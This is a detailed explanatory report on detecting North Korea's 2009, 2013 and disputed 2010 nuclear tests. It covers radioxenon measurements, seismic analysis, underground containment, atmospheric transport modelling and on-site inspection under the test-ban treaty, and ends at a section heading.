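It is hard to give a single probability that the network will detect xenon from a contained test, because detection depends on how much gas escapes, how soon, and where the wind takes it. For the conditions of May 2009, the calculation suggests that stations would probably have detected a prompt leak of much more than 0.1% of the xenon, but might well have missed a smaller one.

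The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that aircraft, or ground sensors nearer the site, can be exposed to concentrations of radioactive material more than a million times higher than distant sensors are. But in 2009 the United States had only two aircraft equipped for this work, and one was usually in maintenance. North Korea reportedly fired several missiles around the time of the test, apparently to keep American and Japanese surveillance planes away.

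### How rock traps the gas

An underground nuclear explosion can partly seal itself in. Hot gas in the cavity pushes the surrounding rock outward. The rock then springs back and locks around the cavity tightly enough to close cracks that have started to form and prevent new ones. American testers called this a "containment cage". Some of the rock also melts and cools into glass, which can plug leaks.

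Small explosions can be harder to contain than large ones because they push the rock outward less forcefully and form a weaker cage. This may be one reason the larger 2009 test leaked less than the 2006 test.

The device also has to be deep enough. American testers used a rule of thumb:

depth in metres ≈ 120 × Y^(1/3)

where Y is the yield in kilotons. The cube root appears because the volume of crushed rock grows roughly in proportion to the energy, so its radius grows with the cube root of the energy. One kiloton needs about 120 metres of rock above it and 4 kilotons about 190, although in practice the Americans buried even their smallest devices at about 180 metres or more. Depth alone isn't enough. One estimate for the 2006 test puts a 0.9-kiloton explosion about 200 metres down, which satisfies the rule, and that test leaked.

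Gas can still escape in several ways. The fastest is venting, when high-pressure gas reaches the surface soon after the explosion through either a natural fracture or the material that plugs the shaft or tunnel. Wet rock makes venting more likely because the water turns to steam, which raises the pressure. Carbonate rock, such as limestone, also raises the pressure because it gives off carbon dioxide when heated. A large vent can carry radioactive particles as well as gas.

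Seepage is slower, with gas moving through small cracks and porous rock over weeks or months and leaving nearly all the solid material behind. After the pressure in the cavity has dropped, changes in air pressure can keep moving the gas upward. When a storm lowers the air pressure at the surface, gas rises through the fractures, and some of it soaks into their porous walls. When the air pressure recovers, the gas in the fractures moves back down, but the gas in the walls stays there and can rise further when the pressure next drops. This "barometric pumping" can eventually bring gas to the surface, usually in amounts that only an instrument at the site could detect.

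The historical record shows how much containment can improve with practice:

| Underground tests | Released radioactivity |
|---|---|
| United States, August 1963 to 1970 | 101 of 335 (30%), by accident |
| United States, 1971 to 1992 | 6 of 388 (1.5%), by accident |
| Soviet Union, Novaya Zemlya | all |
| Soviet Union, Semipalatinsk | about half |

The American improvement followed Baneberry, a 10-kiloton test in Nevada in December 1970 that released a large radioactive cloud. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, then changed its procedures. The rock at Novaya Zemlya contained more water and carbonate than the rock at Semipalatinsk, which probably explains part of the difference between the two Soviet sites.

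These figures don't directly give the chance of detecting a test from far away. Instruments at or near the test sites could register releases too small for a station in another country to detect, but the older instruments may have missed some leaks. Small amounts of noble gas from five American tests between 1984 and 1989 reached the surface days to years later, and only instruments on the site detected them.

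North Korea had carried out one test before 2009, while the Americans had needed hundreds to get their failure rate down to 1.5%. But North Korea could read unclassified American reports on burial depth, rock types and ways of plugging a tunnel. It may also have learned from the leak from its first test, or it may have been lucky with the rock. The Congressional Research Service thought containing the 2009 test was a significant achievement if North Korea had done it by design, but that one test was too few to judge its ability.

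North Korea announced the test, so it was clearly not trying to hide the explosion. Containing it still kept fallout away from China and Russia, and denied foreign laboratories particles they might have used to work out the bomb's fuel and design.

### Could it have been a bluff?

Without xenon, the evidence that the explosion was nuclear was indirect. The seismograms closely resembled those of the 2006 test, which xenon had shown to be nuclear, and the waves came from the same mountains. But a chemical charge in a nearby tunnel would have produced similar records, so the resemblance is stronger evidence against an earthquake than against a chemical explosion. North Korea's announcement is also weak evidence, because a bluffing government would have made the same one. The case that the test was nuclear depends mostly on how hard it would have been to set off enough chemical explosive without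 anyone noticing.

The seismologist Paul Richards thought a bluff was technically possible but highly implausible, according to CTBTO's *Experts sure about nature of the DPRK event*. It would have required firing several thousand tonnes of explosive at the same instant. He argued that this would have been virtually impossible in the circumstances and that other countries would have detected it.

Geoffrey Forden of MIT had also believed that satellites would have spotted the trucks, until he did the arithmetic for the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009). A charge of 2,500 tons of TNT would fit in a cavity 12 metres on each side, and four trucks carrying 10 tons each could deliver it in about two months if they came every night. Forden considered this quite feasible and thought Western governments might not have detected it.

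The charge could have been smaller still. In 1993 American scientists set off about 1,400 tons of chemical explosive underground in Nevada to compare it with a nuclear explosion. One study of the results found that a chemical explosion makes seismic waves as strong as those of a nuclear explosion with about twice the yield. Another calculated a ratio of 1.25. By these ratios, imitating a 4-kiloton nuclear test would take 2,000 to 3,200 tonnes of explosive, and imitating the lowest yield in the table above, 1.2 kilotons, would take 600 to 960 tonnes. The Soviet chemical explosion of 1960 was in that lower range, so the amount of explosive needed didn't make an imitation impossible.

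Firing the charge would have been harder. If parts of it had gone off at slightly different times, as in a mine blast, the seismic waves might have revealed the bluff. North Korea would also have had to keep weeks of deliveries secret at a site that foreign governments were watching closely. And it had much less to gain from faking a nuclear explosion after producing a real one in 2006. A possible motive was to appear to have made progress after a small first test.

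Forden's calculation shows that a bluff was possible, but there is no positive evidence for one. A nuclear test is much more likely, especially given the xenon that escaped from the same site in 2013. But in late 2010 the Congressional Research Service described the question as unresolved, because no published measurement could rule out a chemical explosion.

After the 2009 test, American opponents of the test ban could argue that North Korea had not tried to hide either of its tests, so detecting them was little evidence that the network would catch a state that was trying to cheat. Such a state could muffle the explosion in a large cavity deep under a mountain, which might hide it from both the seismic and the xenon stations. Supporters doubted that anyone could hide more than 1 or 2 kilotons this way, because the cheater would have to dispose of the excavated rock unseen and could not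 count on near-perfect containment. The American record supports them for a country new to testing, since even the United States had accidental releases from almost a third of its tests between 1963 and 1970, but it is less reassuring about a country with long experience.

### On-site inspection

The treaty provides for on-site inspections when the type of an explosion is unknown. Any state party could request one based on IMS data, data from its own satellites and sensors, or both. Until the treaty is in force, inspectors can enter only if the suspected state agrees.

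The Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide on a request for an inspection, and inspectors would have to arrive within six days of the request. Approval takes 30 of the 51 votes, so 22 members could block an inspection by opposing it or abstaining. A well-contained test could make the 30 votes harder to get, because a government that wanted to protect an ally could cite the lack of xenon as a technical reason to vote no. Yet an inspection would be most useful when there is an explosion-like signal but no xenon.

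Every state party would have to admit the inspectors. If one refused, the other parties could recommend collective measures against it or take the matter to the United Nations. These rules would not have bound North Korea, which had not signed the treaty.

The CTBTO's first estimate of the 2009 test's location was already within the treaty's limit of 1,000 square kilometres for an inspection area, but a nuclear cavity is only tens of metres across, so inspectors would have to narrow the search in stages. They could listen for aftershocks, because the rock around a fresh cavity continues to crack and settle, and portable seismometers can locate these tiny movements far more precisely than distant stations can. They would also look for visible signs, such as melted snow, damaged plants or pebbles that the shock threw into bushes.

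They would then test gas from the soil for xenon and argon-37, a radioactive form of argon. A nuclear explosion releases neutrons, which can turn calcium in the surrounding rock into argon-37. Calcium makes up about 4% of the Earth's crust, so a test site without any would be hard to find. A chemical explosion releases no neutrons, so it makes no argon-37.

Argon-37 has a half-life of 35 days, compared with about five days for Xe-133. In a model based on the 1993 Nevada experiment, barometric pumping brings xenon to the surface about 50 days after a well-contained explosion and argon about 80 days after. Only about 0.1% of the original Xe-133 is left when it reaches the surface, compared with around 20% of the argon-37. The experiment used other gases to stand in for the radioactive ones and took place in one kind of rock, so the timing could be quite different elsewhere. The model still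 suggests that inspectors, who should arrive early to record aftershocks, may have to wait weeks before there is any gas to sample.

Argon-37 also has few civilian sources. In *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle*, Kirchner, Gerfen and colleagues (2020) calculated the airborne argon-37 emissions from pressurised-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor. In routine operation, the amount was far below the natural background even at moderate distances. The exception was a reactor that restarts and then runs for a long time without removing the gas from its cooling water. Such a reactor would also emit a lot of argon-41, which would identify it as the source of the argon-37. Argon-37 is therefore a candidate for long-range monitoring too, although the IMS would need automatic equipment to measure it.

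The most conclusive step is to drill into the cavity and recover radioactive debris. That would show that the explosion was nuclear and exactly where it happened.

### Exercises in Jordan and Namibia

The CTBTO has never carried out a real inspection, but it has held large exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026. In Jordan, inspectors spent five weeks searching nearly 1,000 square kilometres with 15 of the 17 techniques the treaty permits, according to Global Issues' *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014). Afterwards, Lassina Zerbo, who then led the CTBTO, said it was "absolutely hopeless" to try to hide a nuclear explosion from the organisation.

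An exercise can't support a claim that strong. It can show whether a large team can move its equipment, run its instruments and combine the results under realistic conditions. But the host has volunteered, and the organisers have written the scenario and know there is something to find. A government hiding a real test could delay the team or argue over access, and the cavity might leak nothing while the inspectors were there.

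The Namibian exercise was scheduled for 10 October to 20 November 2026, with about 250 participants and 150 tonnes of equipment. Its base was in the coastal town of Swakopmund, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reported that by mid-October the teams had begun searching about 900 square kilometres of the surrounding Erongo region for sites the organisers had planted. The CTBTO does not appear to have published the results yet, so it isn't clear how many of these sites the inspectors found.

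## North Korea 2013: radioactive xenon that arrived after 55 days

North Korea's third test, on 12 February 2013, at first looked like the 2009 test, with a clear seismic signal and no radioactive gas. In April, stations in Japan and Russia detected xenon that probably came from the test. Most of the original gas had decayed by then, so analysts had to work out when the xenon had formed, where it had come from, and why it had taken so long to appear.

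### The February signal

The explosion occurred at 02:57:51 GMT. CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013) gives a magnitude of mb 4.9. That corresponds to a yield of about 4 kilotons under the Semipalatinsk relation and about 16 kilotons under the Nevada relation. Under either, the explosion was about three times as large as the 2009 one. Analysts located it to within about 8 kilometres, in an area of 181 square kilometres. Member states had the reviewed bulletin by the following afternoon.

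NORSAR's *Semiannual Technical Summary* (2013) answers a narrower question much more precisely: how far was this explosion from the previous one? Because the two explosions produced such similar records, sliding one along the other gives the difference in travel time more accurately than an analyst could read it from either record alone. With these differences from many IMS stations, NORSAR put the 2013 explosion 400 to 500 metres southwest of the 2009 one. (Any error in the assumed position of the 2009 test carries over to this result.)

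The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), which runs the IMS radionuclide station at Takasaki, checked data from stations in Japan and around North Korea for three weeks. Its *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea* reports no significant sign of a test. On 12 March the CTBTO said it had found no xenon attributable to the explosion either. In *Limit Estimation of Radioxenon Release in DPRK Event*, Kijima (2013) used station data and weather models to estimate that at most 10¹² to 10¹³ becquerels of Xe-133 could have escaped. If it escaped early, that is at most about 0.01% of the Xe-133 from a 10-kiloton explosion.

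The Russian station at Ussuriysk recorded a possible early signal on 14 and 15 February, when it measured two to three times as much Xe-133 as it would in April. Kurzeja, Buckley and colleagues modelled a release from the test site in *Detection of nuclear testing from surface concentration measurements* (2017). The model matched the February readings poorly, so they concluded the gas came from somewhere else. *Review of scientific publications on radioxenon signals at IMS stations*, a later paper by CTBTO staff (Kalinowski, Bourgouin and colleagues), still lists the station's samples from 13 to 20 February among those that may contain traces of the test.

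### The April samples

Takasaki is about 1,000 kilometres from the test site and collects air for 12 hours at a time. The table shows the concentrations reported in JAEA's Japanese-language note on the detections, with times converted to GMT.

| Collection period (GMT) | Xe-133 (mBq/m³) | Xe-131m (mBq/m³) | Xe-131m / Xe-133 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April, 06:54–18:54 | none | none | – |
| 7 April, 18:54 – 8 April, 06:54 | 2.0 ± 0.12 | 0.26 ± 0.09 | 0.13 |
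| 8 April, 06:54–18:54 | 2.9 ± 0.14 | 0.60 ± 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 8 April, 18:54 – 9 April, 06:54 | 1.8 ± 0.12 | 0.37 ± 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 9 April, 06:54–18:54 | 0.70 ± 0.08 | none | – |

Sources date the three samples that contained both isotopes to 7–8, 7–9 or 8–9 April. Japan is nine hours ahead of GMT, so collection of the first sample began early on the morning of 8 April Japanese time but on the evening of 7 April GMT. Some sources also use the date collection started and others the date it ended. Collection of the first sample began 54.7 days after the explosion, which the CTBTO rounds to 55.

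Xe-133 alone would not have attracted much attention, because Takasaki occasionally records high levels of it. Xe-131m is much rarer there. Based on the previous 15 months, the top of the normal range was 0.64 mBq/m³ for Xe-133 and 0.21 mBq/m³ for Xe-131m (Japanese secretariat for test-ban monitoring, 2013). All three samples exceeded both limits. The amounts were still tiny, with Xe-133 at about a hundred-thousandth of its highest level at Takasaki after the Fukushima reactor accident of 2011.

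A few days later, Ussuriysk detected the same two isotopes in two consecutive 12-hour samples, the first starting at noon GMT on 12 April. Ussuriysk is only about 400 kilometres from the test site, but its readings were lower than Takasaki's. Its ratio of Xe-131m to Xe-133 was about eight times as high. CTBTO (2013) announced both detections on 23 April.

### Dating the gas

Xe-131m decays less than half as fast as Xe-133. After 55 days of simple decay, the fractions left, calculated from the half-lives in days, are

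Xe-133: 2^(−55/5.24) ≈ 0.07%

Xe-131m: 2^(−55/11.84) ≈ 4%

The ratio of Xe-131m to Xe-133 therefore rises about 58-fold. It doubles every 9.4 days, so

ratio after *t* days = starting ratio × 2^(*t*/9.4)

Anyone who knows the starting ratio can measure the ratio in a sample and solve for *t*. Mixing with clean air dilutes both isotopes equally, so the result doesn't depend on how much gas escaped or how thinly the wind spread it. The method tolerates measurement error fairly well, since measuring the ratio 20% too high makes the gas look only about two and a half days too old.

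The starting ratio is hard to determine because an explosion creates little of either isotope directly. Most of the Xe-133 comes from the decay of iodine-133, which has a half-life of about 21 hours. The Xe-131m comes from iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days. Given these half-lives, Xe-133 activity in a sealed cavity peaks within three days of the explosion, while Xe-131m activity keeps rising for about two weeks. Analysts therefore have to solve equations for the whole decay chain and make an assumption about how long the xenon stayed with the iodine.

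Liu, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) estimated an age for the middle Takasaki sample in *Characterization of CTBT-Relevant Radioxenon Detections at IMS Stations*. They assumed that the iodine and xenon stayed together, drew many random values for the two concentrations within the measurement errors, and calculated an age for each pair. If the explosion had split uranium, the average age was 47.3 days, with a 95% interval of 41.7 to 51.7 days.

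The true age lies outside that interval. Liu and colleagues give it as 54.5 days, and nearly 56 days passed between the explosion and the end of that sample. Part of the gap between the estimated and true ages may come from the Xe-131m measurement. Liu and colleagues used 0.57 mBq/m³, while the CTBTO's figure in the Japanese notice for the same sample is 0.73, which would add about three days to the estimated age.

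The assumption about iodine is probably a bigger problem. As the cavity cools, iodine and the elements that decay into it condense and sink into the pool of molten rock at the bottom. Xenon that separates from the iodine early does not gain the Xe-131m that forms later, so its ratio stays low and the gas looks younger than it is. This would shift the estimate in the same direction as the actual error. The 95% interval is too narrow because it covers measurement error but not errors in the assumed history of the gas.

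The CTBTO was more cautious in its public statement, where it said only that the ratio fitted nuclear fission more than 50 days before the detection. Even a correct ten-day window would not be enough to pick out one explosion, because the IDC can list more than 100 seismic events in a day, so analysts also needed to know where the air had been.

### Tracing the air

Atmospheric transport modelling uses weather data to calculate how the wind carries a gas. The CTBTO's program, Flexpart, tracks many simulated particles, moving each with the wind and adding small random steps to represent turbulence.

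A forward calculation starts at a suspected source and gives the concentration that should reach each station at each moment. A backward calculation starts with a sample at a station and follows its air back in time. It produces a dilution factor *M* for every square on a map and every three-hour period, such that

*C* = *S* × *M*

where *S* is the amount released in that square and period, in becquerels, and *C* is the concentration it would add to the sample, in becquerels per cubic metre. One backward run per sample covers every possible source, whereas a forward calculation needs a new run for each source. But a single sample can't show how far away the source was, because a strong distant release and a weak nearby one may produce the same concentration. Samples from other times and places narrow the choice, including those with no xenon.

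JAEA ran the calculation backward from Takasaki and found that the seismic location of the test lay within the possible source area. *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test* (De Meutter, Camps and colleagues, 2018) used 57 measurements taken between 5 and 15 April at four stations, in Japan, Russia, China and Mongolia.

They first used a common method to look for places where a short release would produce a pattern of concentrations similar to the measured one. This worked badly because the release could have happened at any time, so a huge area from the Middle East to much of North America matched well. They then calculated, for each square on the map, the sequence of releases that best fitted all 57 measurements, and scored how much disagreement remained. Only two regions scored well, one around North Korea and the other near the border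 between China and Mongolia.

Further checks weakened the case for the border region as the source. When De Meutter and colleagues repeated the calculation with 51 slightly different versions of the weather, the results for that region varied. It also became less likely when they gave less weight to faint readings, which civilian xenon could explain. When they used the Xe-131m data instead of the Xe-133 data, the most likely source was the area around the test site. If the gas did come from there, the best fit was a sharp release on about 6 or 7 April, although it could have begun a few days earlier.

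Kurzeja and colleagues modelled the plume's path forward from the test site. The modelled plume took about two days to reach Takasaki and arrived 0.8 days too early. Like the measurements, it had a central peak with lower levels on either side. It took 0.6 days to reach Ussuriysk and arrived only about 0.1 days late. They also tested Vladivostok as a possible source, because Russia refuels nuclear submarines there and it lies just 100 kilometres south of the Ussuriysk station. The modelled plume from Vladivostok lasted 12 hours instead of the observed 24, and its timing error was much too large for such a short journey.

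Using both isotopes, Kurzeja and colleagues estimated a 96% probability that the gas detected at Ussuriysk on 12–13 April came from the test site. That number is better read as a score, because it depends on a somewhat arbitrary seven-day comparison period and on treating how well the model fits the data as if it were a probability. The agreement in timing at two stations is more persuasive.

### An opened tunnel or a slow leak?

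Gas from a single release should have nearly the same isotope ratio at both stations, after allowing for a few days of decay. An eightfold difference would take about 28 days of simple decay (three doublings), but the samples were only about five days apart. Liu and colleagues calculated how the ratio at each station should change with time, including measurement error. The two ranges did not overlap, so they concluded that there had been two distinct releases.

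Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues (2014) had also concluded, in *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System*, that one release could not explain all the observations. They estimated that each release contained about 0.7 terabecquerels of Xe-131m, or 1 to 10% of the xenon from a 10-kiloton explosion. The range is wide because the total depends on how the gas escaped and how completely the xenon had separated from the elements that produce it. If the yield was 4 kilotons, the same amount of gas would be 2.5 times as large a share.

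A rough check gives a similar answer. At the Takasaki ratio of about 0.2, the first release would have contained some 3.5 terabecquerels of Xe-133. Correcting for 55 days of decay multiplies that by about 1,400, giving 5 × 10¹⁵ becquerels, or about 5% of the Xe-133 from a 10-kiloton explosion. By these estimates, a larger share of the gas escaped than in 2006, when about 0.7% leaked, but it was much harder to detect because it came out so late.

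To explain why the mountain released gas twice within a week after holding it for seven weeks, Ringbom and colleagues suggested that North Korea had opened and ventilated the tunnels. Carrigan, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Delayed signatures of underground nuclear explosions*, developed this idea with a model based on an experiment in Nevada. At the site of a 1989 nuclear test, they pumped air and a tracer gas into the column of rubble above the old cavity for ten days. The tracer reached the surface in less than two days. They used this result and pressure measurements to work out how easily gas moves through the rock, and then simulated how xenon from an explosion would move.

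In the simulation, heat drives xenon out of the cavity while the iodine stays behind. Xenon that reaches a tunnel early is mostly Xe-133, and it gains no new Xe-131m without iodine nearby. The iodine in the cavity keeps producing Xe-131m after much of the Xe-133 has left. The ratio of Xe-131m to Xe-133 is therefore low in the tunnel and high in the cavity. The Takasaki samples matched the simulated tunnel gas, and the Ussuriysk samples matched the simulated cavity gas.

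Carrigan and colleagues think that workers first opened an outer tunnel and, a few days later, finished drilling into the cavity. Testers commonly drill back to collect debris and find out how well a device worked. The simulation also suggested a yield of 5 to 8 kilotons, in line with seismic estimates, but the agreement is weak support because the measurement error allowed anything from 1 to 10 kilotons.

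Kurzeja and colleagues favour the explanation that gas leaked steadily through April and Ussuriysk detected it only when the wind blew the right way. They suggest barometric pumping as the cause, because air pressure at the test site reached its lowest level, 1,002 millibars, on 7 April, when the Takasaki gas seems to have escaped. It fell to the same level again between 12 and 14 April. They also found possible traces at Ussuriysk on 3 and 22 April, although in each case one of the two isotopes was close to its background level. *Evaluation of subsurface transport processes of delayed gas signatures* cites a prediction that slow seepage could produce measurable concentrations at distances from tens of kilometres to more than a thousand.

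Low pressure explains the timing well but not, by itself, why the ratio jumped eightfold in five days. To cause that jump, the gas must have come from parts of the mountain where the xenon had different histories. Opening a tunnel and then drilling into the cavity would account for both the timing and the ratios, so it seems the better explanation. The evidence for it is indirect, though, and low pressure could have helped the gas out of an open tunnel.

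### Could a reactor have released it?

Analysts usually tell an explosion from a reactor by plotting the ratio of Xe-135 to Xe-133 against the ratio of Xe-133m to Xe-131m. This was impossible in April 2013 because, 55 days after the test, Xe-133m had gone through 25 half-lives and Xe-135 through more than 140, so neither was left to measure.

The ratio of the two remaining isotopes did not show whether the xenon came from an explosion. Liu and colleagues found that the Takasaki ratios were within the range of the station's ordinary daily samples, which civilian sources explain. The samples stood out only because they combined an ordinary ratio with unusually high concentrations of both isotopes. According to Kalinowski and colleagues, the IDC's standard ratio checks did not identify any of the ten samples first linked to the 2006 and 2013 nuclear tests as coming from an explosion.

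A reactor that had stopped about seven weeks earlier and then vented old gas could have produced a similar mixture. Mika Nikkinen, a radionuclide expert at the CTBTO, acknowledged in April 2013 that a reactor or other nuclear activity could explain the xenon under certain conditions. He said the CTBTO was still examining the alternatives and had no information about such a release. According to Kurzeja and colleagues, Ringbom and colleagues thought northern China, which was also upwind, was an unlikely origin because they knew of no xenon sources there.

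Nobody strictly excluded a civilian source. Kalinowski and colleagues list other sources as "not excluded" in their review, but still rate the link to the test as "close to certain". That rating seems reasonable, because a reactor would have had to release gas of about the right age, from about the right direction, within reach of two stations, two months after a known explosion. But the argument depends heavily on the seismic record and North Korea's announcement, which gave analysts a date and place to check. The IDC's routine matching of xenon with seismic events allows for delays of up to 60 days, so the 2013 gas, which arrived after 55, was only just within the limit.

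### Uranium or plutonium?

Foreign governments wanted to know whether North Korea had used plutonium, as it was thought to have done before, or highly enriched uranium, which would have suggested it had a second way of making bombs. The two fuels split into slightly different proportions of lighter elements, so in principle analysts could tell from the xenon which fuel was used.

In practice, the difference was too small to identify the fuel. Liu and colleagues calculated an age of 47.3 days for the middle Takasaki sample if the fuel was uranium and 45.5 days if it was plutonium. That 1.8-day gap corresponds to a difference of about 15% in the isotope ratio, which is less than the 19% uncertainty in the Xe-131m measurement alone. Better counting would not have been enough, because the gas's history underground had changed the ratio by far more than 15%, as the eightfold difference between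 the two stations shows. Ringbom and colleagues concluded that the ratios gave no information about the fuel. Radioactive particles might have provided some, but no station detected any.

### Newer xenon samplers

In April 2013 the stations in China and Mongolia took one xenon sample every 24 hours, and those at Takasaki and Ussuriysk took one every 12 hours. The plume at Ussuriysk appeared in only two samples, too few to show much of its shape. Shorter samples would let analysts compare the plume's arrival and departure with the models more closely, if the equipment can still measure xenon in the smaller volume of air.

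De Meutter and colleagues say that two improved sampler designs, SAUNA III and a new generation of SPALAX, make it more likely that a station will measure all four xenon isotopes in one sample. That would help most with a prompt leak, because the plot of four isotopes works only within a few days of an explosion. No sampler could have found Xe-135 in April 2013, 55 days after the test, because it had already decayed.

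For a late release, the main benefit is greater sensitivity to Xe-131m. If a new sampler can detect concentrations *k* times lower than an old one, it can detect the same release after a further delay of

extra days = half-life × log₂ *k*

Doubling the sensitivity extends the detection window by 12 days for Xe-131m and 5 days for Xe-133, and tripling it extends the window by about 19 and 8 days. Greater sensitivity also matters for smaller releases. If a third as much gas had escaped in April 2013, the highest Xe-131m reading at Takasaki would have been about 0.2 mBq/m³, which is within the station's normal range.

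These figures don't translate into a fixed increase in how often the network would detect a test, because detection depends on how much gas escapes, when, and whether the wind carries it to a station. More sensitive equipment also picks up more civilian xenon, so analysts would have more detections to explain. Better measurements that halved the error in the ratio would still roughly halve the spread of about two and a half days in Liu and colleagues' age estimate, but they would not correct an age that was a week too low because of what happened to the iodine.

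## The disputed 2010 claim: radioactive traces without a clear seismic event

In 2009, seismic stations recorded a North Korean explosion, but nobody reported any radioactive gas from it. In mid-May 2010, four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected fresh nuclear fission products, although no seismic network had reported an explosion. Lars-Erik De Geer of the Swedish Defence Research Agency argued in *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* (2012) that North Korea had secretly carried out two very small nuclear tests. Seismologists soon disputed this, and the argument is still unresolved.

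### Xenon at Geojin and barium on Okinawa

On 13 May, Geojin, a South Korean station about 10 kilometres from the border, measured 2.45 mBq/m³ of Xe-133 and 10.01 mBq/m³ of Xe-135. Xe-135 decays so quickly that the gas could only be a few days old. The ratio of Xe-135 to Xe-133 was about four, whereas at Geojin it had stayed below 0.55 since 2007. The figures became public through a South Korean legislator, and De Geer had to estimate the sampling times and measurement errors.

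Two days later, the IMS station on Okinawa began detecting barium-140 (half-life 12.8 days) and lanthanum-140 (1.7 days) on its air filters, and it kept detecting them for eight days. Ussuriysk in Russia detected roughly a tenth as much lanthanum. Takasaki in Japan recorded a rise in xenon-133 that peaked at 1.49 mBq/m³. In *Scientific American*'s "Isotopes Hint at North Korean Nuclear Weapons Tests in 2010", De Geer said that none of the experts who looked at the Russian and Japanese data could explain them.

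The barium was the strangest finding because it is a solid and should have travelled with other solid or easily condensed fission products, such as iodine-131 and tellurium-132, but the stations found neither. De Geer proposed that it had escaped as its gaseous precursor, xenon-140, which has a half-life of 13.6 seconds and decays through caesium into barium. If the xenon reached the open air within seconds, it would leave the solids behind and turn into barium as it drifted. After one minute only about 5% of the xenon-140 is left, and after five minutes practically none.

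Gas leaking from a reactor would normally take much longer to get through the fuel and the surrounding barriers, so De Geer concluded that an explosion had driven it out. He also had two precedents in which Swedish stations had collected debris unusually rich in barium-140 from shallow underground nuclear tests.

### The date and the yield

Lanthanum-140 forms when barium-140 decays, so the ratio between them shows how old the barium is. If the barium starts out pure, the ratio of lanthanum to barium activity after *t* days is

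ratio = 1.15 × (1 − 2^(−*t*/1.93))

The ratio of lanthanum-140 to barium-140 activity reaches 0.59 two days after fission, 0.88 after four and 1.06 after seven. After that it changes too little to give a useful date. De Geer used the first Okinawa sample to date the fission to 06:00 GMT on 11 May, with a one-standard-error range covering all of 10 and 11 May.

That date depends on a correction for the detector. Lanthanum can emit two gamma rays in a single decay, and when both hit the detector at once, it records them as one ray of higher energy. De Geer therefore raised the lanthanum count by 23%. Without the correction, the range would have started at 14:00 on 13 May, when Geojin was probably already collecting its xenon.

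The xenon fitted less well. Geojin detected no Xe-133m, but an explosion on 11 May should have produced a ratio of Xe-133m to Xe-133 at least 2.6 times the highest the station could have missed. De Geer suggested that the cavity already contained Xe-133 from an earlier test. He placed that test around 15 April, a national holiday, because a North Korean newspaper announced on 12 May that a nuclear fusion reaction had succeeded that day in April. This was the weakest part of his argument, since it added a second unrecorded explosion to explain the missing Xe-133m. In *Reinforced evidence of a low-yield nuclear test in North Korea* (2013), he argued for a single test on 11 May. One explosion can produce the measured ratios if the xenon separates early from the iodine that decays into it.

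De Geer based his yield limits on the lack of a seismic signal, not on the radioactivity. Because seismic stations had recorded nothing, he put the explosion at no more than 50 tonnes of TNT, or 200 tonnes if a cavity had muffled it fourfold. The barium readings implied that roughly one tonne's worth of fission gas had escaped promptly, give or take a factor of ten, but the explosion could have been much larger than the leak. Scientific American reported his upper limits as the size of the tests, "in the range of 50-200 tonnes". According to slides by Richards (2015), the 50-tonne limit rested on advice De Geer got in a phone call to NORSAR.

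### How small an explosion could have gone unnoticed?

In *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) rejected the 50-tonne limit. They searched the seismic records of one sensitive Chinese station, Mudanjiang, for the five days in De Geer's scenarios (14 to 16 April and 10 and 11 May). They did not analyse the radioactive measurements.

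They slid the seismograms of the 2006 and 2009 tests along the record, looking for a stretch with the same shape. As a trial, they used the 2006 seismogram to search for the 2009 test, which stood out with a score of 9.8. When they searched the five days with the 2009 seismogram, nothing scored above 7.0. The best matches for the two seismograms also came at different times, as one would expect from noise.

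They then calculated the largest event that the noise could have hidden, which was magnitude 1.15 in April and 1.39 in May. For the second figure, the relation they used,

magnitude = 4.25 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

with Y in kilotons, gives a yield of only about 0.15 tonnes. But that stretches a relation for kiloton explosions down by a factor of several thousand. Their other evidence is more convincing. In 1998 scientists set off ten chemical charges of one to two tonnes in northeastern China, and a standard detection program finds five of them in Mudanjiang's records. Schaff and colleagues settled on a limit of about one tonne for an explosion in solid contact with the rock near the test site. With De Geer's fourfold muffling, the limit would be about 4 tonnes instead of 200.

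This rules out the larger tests De Geer had in mind, at least at the known site on those days. Schaff and colleagues accepted that they could not exclude a test of around a tonne. Elsewhere in North Korea, where they had no earlier explosion to use as a pattern, they could have missed an event of up to about magnitude 2. Richards told State of the Planet (2012) that a false alarm could start a war.

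### Following the wind

In *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010*, Wright (2013) tested De Geer's scenario with a weather model. Air that left the test site at 06:00 on 11 May passed almost directly over Okinawa on 15–16 May, when the barium first appeared there. Air that left 36 hours later passed close to Geojin at about the time of the xenon sample. Wright concluded that the test site was the most likely source, and that the amounts were consistent with a muffled test of up to a few hundred tonnes. A yield that high is very hard to reconcile with the seismic limit.

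Wright supported only part of De Geer's case. He thought most or all of the xenon at Takasaki did not come from a test, because much of it was within the station's usual range and the Xe-135 recorded on 18 May was far too fresh. The barium at Ussuriysk was also hard to explain, since the main plume went south. Some of the air would have had to linger over the Sea of Japan and then turn north to carry barium there.

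Such paths are uncertain. Wright gives a typical error of 20–30% of the distance travelled, or at least 300 to 500 kilometres by the time the air reaches Okinawa. He also calculated paths from reactors in Japan, South Korea, China and Taiwan and from Russian and Chinese naval bases. Only the Uljin power station in South Korea and the Russian base at Bolshoi Kamen were even marginally possible sources of the traces at both Okinawa and Geojin, and either would have had to leak more than once or for several days.

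### A tiny event on 12 May

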